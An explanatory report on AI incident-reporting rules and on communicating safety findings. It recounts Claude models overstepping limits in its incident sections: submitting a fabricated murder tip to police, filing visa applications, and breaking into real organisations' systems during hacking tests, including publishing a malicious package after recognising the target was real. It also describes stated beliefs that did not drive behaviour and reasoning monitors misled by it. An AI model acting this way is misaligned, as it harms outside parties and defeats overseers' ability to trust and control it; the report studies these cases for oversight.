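When an incident happens, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to meet any legal duties and to share details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the last practice is to inform the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. The developer decides when informing the public is appropriate.

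### Duties in law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. After becoming aware that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

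California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) describes these as incidents relating to death, bodily injury, property damage or "model control loss", but under the statute a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The one category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category is the closest California comes to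 OpenAI's criteria. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Other states, including Illinois with SB 315, are taking up the subject. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's act and the EU code.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Required content | Does the public see it? |
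|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI judges to meet its criteria; no harm needed | The public | Reported targets of six and twelve business days | What happened, any harm, how OpenAI found and investigated it, its interpretation, open questions, remedies | Yes |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Affected parties and federal officials | Immediately | No set list | Expected, in no set form |
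| Federal practices | Control incidents and near-misses | NIST and the NSA, voluntarily | No fixed number of days | Technical details of the incident | "Where appropriate" |
| EU code | Serious incidents, mostly defined by harm | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Two to fifteen days | Harm, chain of events, causes, response | Not as a rule |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly defined by harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, whether it involved internal use | Only in anonymised yearly summaries |
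| New York's RAISE Act | A similar list of serious incidents | A state office | 72 hours | Similar core facts | Not as a rule |

The legally binding rules mostly cover reports to officials about events that hurt people. The framework for telling the public about harmless events is OpenAI's, and the company can change it at any time.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the page's form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. The site's spam filter caught the message before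 an investigator saw it.

Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the police department's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, for a total of 81. The company and the police made the case public on October 9.

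The reporting deadlines could have shortened only the nine days, because they all start at discovery:

- Immediate disclosure, as the White House demanded two days later, would have saved up to nine days.
- OpenAI's reported six-business-day target would have saved one day, if Anthropic had adopted it and counted from detection. The twelve-day target would have saved none.
- California's law would not have applied, since nobody was hurt. If it had, nine days would have been well within the limit of 15.
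- New York's 72 hours would have saved six days if the act had been in force and had covered the event, but its list of serious incidents probably wouldn't include a tip that nobody read.
- The EU code would probably not have applied either, for the same reason.

To shorten the 72 days, a developer has to notice misbehaviour sooner. Only the federal practices cover this in any detail. They recommend that operators define each agent's permitted actions before a test, monitor whether it departs from them, and set up channels for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel would not have helped here, because the filter hid the tip from investigators and the model had left the name and contact fields blank.

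A monitor that checked only whether the model broke its instructions could also have missed the false tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Forbidding the model to submit any forms on live websites would have been a better safeguard.

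This gap also makes the event hard to classify. Sending invented evidence to the police surely breaks an implicit policy, and the federal definition includes implicit policies. But someone would still have to decide whether a message that no investigator read was "significant". If it wasn't, the event might be a near-miss, which developers can also report to NIST and the NSA.

Other developers besides Anthropic have had delays this long. According to TechRadar's contributor, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Members of Congress have also asked about detection. After Anthropic disclosed earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests, the Office of Rep. Casar asked in a follow-up letter whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.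 A developer can meet every deadline in the table without having good answers to these questions.

### Whether a harmless event should count

Anthropic's report of October 9 included another case, in which an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic didn't name the agency. The State Department separately said that an Anthropic model had filed 20 visa applications on the department's public website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats the two accounts as describing the same episode, probably correctly.

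All 20 applications were incomplete, so the department processed none of them, and it said that nobody had compromised its systems. Rules based on harm would not have required a report, but a similar event would probably qualify as an unauthorised action under OpenAI's criteria. The federal definition of a control incident also applies even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

The best reason to count the forms is that Anthropic's controls did not make them harmless. The model reached the live site, and the applications failed because they lacked information the department needed. A more thorough model might have produced applications that a consular officer had to deal with. Near-miss reporting exists for cases where luck prevented harm, since the same fault may do damage next time. The fault also recurred, and 20 submissions suggest a problem with the test rather than an oddity.

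On the other hand, reports of trivial events could bury the serious ones. So far the numbers are manageable. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true total is over 80. But if agents fill in millions of forms a day, a duty to report every stray submission would produce more reports than anyone would read. Grouping repeated minor events into one report with a total would avoid most of this excess.

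A harmless event can also sound much worse once it is public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the White House describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Unauthorized" is fair, but "fraudulent" suggests an intention to deceive for gain, which the published facts about the forms don't show. This is a reason to report such events with a severity rating and an explanation, so that officials and journalists don't have to supply their own.

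Reports of the visa case disagree about when it happened. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. Anthropic found the cases in late September 2026, so depending on the report, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year or for a few months at most. A required timeline with the dates of the event, its detection and its notification would settle this.

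### Candour and liability

A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same information would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in a case that OpenAI calls "completely without merit". Clayton told developers that if their product breaks into a website, "you are responsible".

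That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it gives companies a reason to write less and may also discourage them from looking for incidents. Anthropic found most of its October cases by reviewing old transcripts. PJ Media quotes the company's explanation that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to less serious events. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to report, and no deadline that starts at discovery would have applied to it. Penalties for late reporting therefore work badly without some duty to monitor.

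One proposal is to protect people who report. Hoefer cites GovAI, an AI governance think tank, which recommends extending reporting regimes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The usual precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe situations in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which has that power, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

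NIST could play NASA's part, since it also writes guidance without punishing anyone. But removing names would work less well for AI. Thousands of pilots might have had the same close call, whereas only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of the test could easily identify the company. Aviation protects individuals who might lose their licence. The nearest equivalent in AI is protection for employees, which California's law provides for some safety staff. Protecting the company would be a much larger concession.

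It would also be open to abuse. A developer could report an embarrassing failure quickly to keep it out of court, leaving victims with less evidence than before. American law gives narrower protection to air crash investigations. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a civil suit for damages, but the factual record its investigators compile can still be evidence. For AI, a law could protect a developer's analysis of why its safeguards failed while leaving the event, the dates and the original logs open to use. It could withdraw the protection from any company that concealed an incident or failed to tell the people affected.

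With confidential reporting, officials would learn more, but the public might learn no more than it does now. The Philadelphia police needed to know which company had sent the tip, and they could not have learned that from a database with the names removed. Confidential reporting makes sense only in addition to notifying victims and publishing the basic facts.

### Whether the rules require context

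None of these rules guarantees a lay reader the context needed to judge an incident. OpenAI's list of required content comes closest, because it includes how the company discovered the behaviour and what remains unknown. As Financial Express describes it, though, the list omits the denominator and any comparison with other models. California requires a "short and plain" description, which would suit a lay reader, but it goes to a state office. The EU code requires more detail, which goes to regulators. The White House demanded openness towards the public but didn't say what a report should explain.

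Someone in Philadelphia who hears that an AI model made up a tip about a murder might ask whether the company had forbidden this, how many pages the model had visited, how many other forms it had sent, and whether other models do the same. Anthropic answered the first question voluntarily, and no rule would have required it to answer the others in public.

NIST plans to examine how its reporting guidance could address technical evidence and "incident context", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The work grew out of a workshop on incident management, so this context is mainly what responders need. Including the number of transcripts or test runs that the developer searched to find the event would be a small addition that also helps other readers. A company that discovers an incident by searching transcripts should be able to count them, and readers could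 then distinguish 20 stray forms in a hundred tests from 20 in ten million.

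## Caveats, denominators and explanations

Other facts besides the number of tests searched can change what a finding means. Researchers have measured, mostly with health news, whether such facts reach the public and how people respond to them, and the results on the whole favour including them. But context can also be wrong, as it was in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models with an explanation that it later had to correct.

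### Facts that change a finding

A denominator turns a count into a rate, and a *baseline* gives readers another rate to compare it with. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the company gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. If existing tools would find most of the same flaws, the model adds little. If nine in ten of its reports are false alarms, an engineer has to check ten reports, on average, to find one real flaw.

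A percentage can lack a baseline too. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, according to Business Standard. That score is poor if the researchers agree with each other 95% of the time, but good if they agree only 62% of the time.

The test set-up covers the prompt, the tools and the options open to the model. The 84% blackmail rate, for instance, came from a scenario that left the model two options. Less visible choices also matter. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 post that safety results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

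Readers also need to know whether the usual safeguards were on during a test. Developers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so they can measure what the model can do by itself. Most customers never use the model in that state, so the result is a poor estimate of what will happen in their own accounts, though it is still relevant to them because filters sometimes fail. A good result with the filters on is little evidence of how the model will behave if someone gets around them.

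Comparing a model with others on the same test shows whether a fault is specific to one product or common to the technology. Finally, a statement of uncertainty shows how far the true figure might be from the published one. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* "Roughly twice as fast" is a fair summary, but the data are also consistent with only 1.5 times the earlier rate.

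### A doubled risk

The best-known case of a missing baseline comes from medicine. In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. It sent urgent letters to about 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and public health officials, and made an emergency announcement to the media.

Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues give the missing numbers in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007). About one in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with about two in 7,000 on the newer ones. There are two correct ways to state the difference:

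relative risk = (2/7,000) ÷ (1/7,000) = 2

absolute increase = 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points.

The relative risk is useful to a scientist studying whether the new ingredient has an effect, but a woman deciding whether to keep taking the pill needs the absolute increase. Many women who heard only that the risk had doubled stopped taking it. Abortions in England and Wales had been falling since 1990, but rose by an estimated 13,000 in the year after the warning, with roughly one additional birth for each additional abortion. Pregnancy also carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill.

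The 13,000 is an estimate, since nobody knows how many abortions there would have been without the warning. But the timing fits, and an offsetting benefit is hard to find. Farmer and colleagues (2000) found no significant fall in clots among British pill users after the warning, although far fewer women were taking the newer pills. Clots are so rare that a small improvement would have been difficult to detect.

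The sevenfold increase that Simula's researchers highlighted for Mythos 5 has the same gap. It can be harder to fill for AI models because often nobody has recorded how frequently earlier models did something in ordinary use, whereas doctors had years of records on the older pills.

### Whether caveats reach the news

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked this in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

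| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Exaggerating also seemed to gain the universities little, since exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with later press releases and found the same association between exaggeration in releases and in news.

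An association can't show that the press release caused the exaggeration in the news, because an exciting study might lead the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. For some releases, they proposed headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they proposed an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. They proposed both changes for a third group and neither for a fourth. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

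Press officers could refuse the researchers' suggested changes, and some who received no suggestions wrote cautiously anyway, so the groups ended up more alike than planned. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested wording that matched it, and in 52% when they had not. Caveats appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested them and in 10% when they had not, a difference that chance could explain.

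The gap was much wider when the researchers sorted the releases by their actual wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a cautious release and 32% after an overstated one. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the release included one, and journalists almost never added one when it did not. Unlike the comparison by random assignment, this one may be confounded, since press officers who accept a caveat may also differ in the studies they promote.

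That is discouraging for a developer that relies on a separate paragraph of limitations. Writing each limitation into the main claim seems to work better, because a reporter who repeats the claim then repeats the limitation too.

In the trial, caveats did not clearly reduce the chance of coverage. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people news stories with and without caveats. The caveats made readers more cautious about the findings without making the stories less interesting to them.

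### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Officials and companies also worry that people will stop trusting a number if it is admitted to be uncertain. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and India's tiger population. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some saw a verbal statement that the true value could be higher or lower.

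People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. A range shows readers how wrong the figure might be, while "could be higher or lower" leaves them to guess the size of the error.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments with about 6,500 people. Participants trusted a claim less, and used it less in their decisions, when a label said the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. A label saying the evidence was of high quality made little difference compared with no label.

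People seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. A developer with a weak test can therefore benefit by saying nothing about the test's quality, much as senders benefited from silence in the disclosure game run by Jin and colleagues. The fall in trust after a low-quality label is also the right response, because a caveat that never changed anyone's confidence would be useless.

### Warnings about AI health advice

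AI products often carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of warning with more specific ones. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 540 American adults, of whom 500 passed an attention check. Everyone looked at the same five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions.

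The comparison group of 116 people saw only the short warning at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered risks of language models in general, and others covered risks specific to health. Half of the card designs also explained the causes, for example that a model generates text by probability.

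On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who saw the cards, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (effect size −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did (an effect of −0.26). Explaining the causes made no clear difference.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected people to become more confident in deciding when to rely on AI, but confidence averaged 3.97 with the short warning and 3.85 with the cards, a difference small enough to be chance. In exploratory analyses, people who already knew more about AI grew more confident after the cards, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. The researchers ran 15 such tests, so a few might have shown an effect by chance.

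The design can't separate the effect of specific wording from the effect of the amount of teaching. The comparison group saw no cards, only one line of small print, while the others read several screens of teaching, each with a five-second delay. The comparison between health-specific and general cards is fairer because both groups read cards. The study also didn't measure whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones, and people can trust every answer a little less without learning which ones to check.

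### From health news to AI news

Some of these results should carry over to AI fairly well. The experiments on stated uncertainty covered unemployment and tigers as well as medicine, so the small loss of trust from giving a numerical range is probably not limited to health. Health and AI reporters both work quickly from documents they didn't write, and a caveat missing from the summary is unlikely to appear in the story.

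The source of the distortion may differ. The universities in Sumner and colleagues' study exaggerated their findings, whereas Anthropic stated the conditions of the blackmail test and several news outlets left them out. Better press releases would help less in that case. Readers may also see a company's caveat about its own alarming result as an excuse, a suspicion that a university researcher does not face when adding a caveat to an exciting finding. None of the experiments tested this, and the only one about AI, by Zhou and colleagues, dealt with advice to users rather than news of a test result.

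All of these studies also take for granted that the added context is true.

### The break-ins and Anthropic's first explanation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. The models had been told in their instructions that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left them with internet access.

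Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company unconnected with the exercise and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

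Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its test. Anthropic said the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. It also pointed out that its most recent model was the one that stopped.

A reader would have concluded that the models had made an honest mistake, that newer models were less likely to repeat it, and that sealing off the test environment would solve most of the problem. In an August letter on the website of Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress repeated the words "misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" when summarizing the events, though they also asked what the models' reasoning showed.

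Anthropic's July post disclosed some facts that fit this explanation badly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said Mythos 5's conduct fell "short of ideal behavior". An attentive reader could have used these facts to reject the post's overall judgement, but a summary of the post would naturally repeat it.

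Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed in stages. A critic's list of complaints, repeated in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company no longer blamed security alone.

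### The September account

The full assessment followed on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In it, Anthropic added a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

| Point | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six test runs | Four, in seven test runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
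| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Explanation | Mainly a misconfigured test | The same misconfiguration, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation | Anthropic accepted it as the model's belief | Anthropic found the claim poorly justified and partly doubted that it was genuine |
| The research model that stopped | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly a lucky outcome |

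Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to the change. Anthropic showed each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of cases. So the model could recognise the real internet, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

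The researchers also stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. A few hundred actions into the run, that share had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence of a real internet had grown. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

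The most telling method was *resampling*, in which researchers edit the evidence at some point in the record and run the model again from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs either way. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from taking that route.

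Reminders about the permitted targets became less effective after a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects this happens because the model's own recent activity outweighs its instructions.

Resampling also weakened the most encouraging result in the July post. The research model had stopped its attack in the original run, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model continued most of the time. The post had warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, yet it still listed the stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

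The fourth incident raises another problem for the first explanation. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried to give up, but a flaw in the test prevented it from ending the session. It then broke into an outside organisation. It never described its surroundings as a simulation, but in 87% of its reasoning it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the authorised exercise. Opus 4.7 had known that its target was real. A mistaken belief in a simulation can't explain either model's actions, though a mistaken belief about permission might.

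Other new facts made the events look less harmful. Anthropic now thinks that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. It found no sign that any model had pursued goals beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done.

### How to read the correction

Anthropic did not find evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, and it describes its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, so the company has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. It found no definite root cause in training. An investigation of the incidents by METR, an outside group, may change the explanation again.

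The July account was partly right, since Anthropic still believes that the break-ins would not have occurred if the environments had been sealed. Both the open connection and the models' recklessness were necessary, so readers of a post that presents only one as the explanation may conclude that only that one needs fixing. An engineer who believed the July version would check the network settings, while one who read the September version would also worry about every agent that is deliberately given internet access. The UK AI Security Institute had reported such a case on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers connected it to the internet on purpose.

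Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's staff had relied on the same reasoning in July, which suggests that the original mistake was a natural one.

The company blames its haste to disclose for the problems with its explanation. It identified the three incidents on July 24 and published six days later, and waiting until September for a sounder explanation would have been worse. But it could have published the events at once and said that it did not yet know how far the models were at fault. Logs record what a model did, while any explanation of why it did so is a hypothesis that needs testing. The July post promised updates if details changed, but it stated its explanation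 much more firmly than the evidence allowed.

In a letter of September 2, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had described follow-up experiments while giving little information about their results. The letter objected in particular to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents, an assurance nobody outside the company could check. A week later Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. It also reported testing several safeguards on the three original incidents. It said the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in one of its coding products would have blocked two.

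The letter also asked which models, periods and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. This matters because the apparent rate depends heavily on which records are searched. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Between July and September, Anthropic widened the search to include many records unrelated to hacking exercises, so the roughly 3,000-fold drop in the rate does not mean the models became that much safer. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things.

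After the wider search, Anthropic said it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which is a narrower claim than saying it had found no other cases at all. A month later it disclosed the false police tip and the visa forms, and The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the company considers these less serious than the earlier incidents.

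### Claims that stay within their evidence

Anthropic wrote in its November 13 post on how to build safety evaluations that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports that the company wants developers to state their statistical uncertainty and document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

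The post also warns against using proxies that don't measure safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well if judged by how often it refused, but it would fail a person who needed help. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends recording unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and testing whole conversations, since a model may refuse at first but comply after several follow-up questions.

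Anthropic also recommends that developers separate observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a change alters that behaviour. Doing so would have prevented the July mistake. Reading the transcripts in July was an observational test, while the resampling experiments were causal tests and showed that the model's stated belief had little influence on what it did.

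Anthropic had already limited one of its September claims in this way. In the simulated exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The company called the lower rate an improvement but still concerning. It added that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The models were right, so the result may not show what they would do on the real internet.

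The UK AI Security Institute took similar care in *RepliBench* (2025), a report on whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. Its researchers split the problem into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money or setting up a server, and tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups. But the researchers concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves at the time, because they still struggled with some steps, and success at separate steps doesn't show that a model can complete the whole chain.

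The researchers gave each model ten attempts at a task and counted it as a success if any attempt worked, so the denominator of the success rate is sets of ten attempts rather than single attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%, which means the model fails about 14 of every 15 attempts. The ten-attempt rate matters to someone who can retry freely, but someone who expects to catch the first failure will care more about the single-attempt rate.

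The institute's reassuring conclusion covered five models available in the spring of 2025, and the researchers added that such models were improving rapidly. Repeating the conclusion now without its date is careless, because readers may apply it to newer models that it didn't cover.

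## Headlines and wording

Caveats in an article don't help the many people who read only its headline. A headline usually has room for one claim, so whoever writes it decides which part of a safety finding most of the public will see.

### Links that people share unread

S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts for *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024). In about 75% of the shares, people had not clicked the link before sharing it. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the data covered links that American users had shared more than 100 times between 2017 and 2020. People shared political links unread more often than neutral ones, especially when the content matched their own politics.

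Someone who shares a story about an AI model without opening it passes on the headline and a line or two of preview. The test conditions, if the reporter included them, are usually further down in the story. Sundar thinks people may also assume their friends have checked the stories they share, so an unread story can gain credibility as it spreads.

The 75% probably overstates how often people share stories they know nothing about, because some will have read the article on the newspaper's own site before sharing it on Facebook. The data also end about two years before ChatGPT appeared. They come from election seasons, and people may open a story about AI more often than one about a candidate they already dislike. Still, *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training people to recognise clickbait, cites an estimate that only 40%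 of news readers go past the headline.

### Readers who do open the article

An accurate article does not fully undo a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles under headlines that emphasised a secondary point. These headlines could mislead readers without stating anything plainly false. In a later study, *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, people who read an article under a clickbait headline were less likely to remember key facts than people who saw an accurate headline.

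The effect of a misleading headline depended on the kind of article. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a New Yorker account of the results for factual articles. Readers remembered a trend in the headline, such as a falling burglary rate, better than an opposite trend mentioned only in the text. But they still drew sound conclusions, because the mismatch was obvious enough to notice and correct for. With opinion articles, a misleading headline could change readers' judgement of the subject even when the article pointed the other way.

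Stories about AI safety tests usually mix facts, such as the rate at which a model blackmailed someone, with judgements about how much to worry. If the results carry over to these stories, someone who finishes a careful story under an alarming headline may remember the rate but forget that the model had only two options, and may also worry more than the story justifies.

*The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) describes earlier experiments in which people kept relying on a mistaken explanation of a news event after reading the correction. People who heard in July 2026 that a misconfigured test had led Anthropic's models to break into real systems may therefore still attribute the break-ins to a network fault, even if they also read the September account.

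### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with the opening lines of the stories. This is close to what people see on social media, where few open the story. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about its present harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject rather than tone.

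Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who saw the catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | 0.28 higher | 0.25 higher |
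| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | 0.18 higher | 0.12 higher, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | 0.36 higher, possibly chance | 0.07 higher, possibly chance |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | 0.42 lower, borderline | 0.11 higher, possibly chance |

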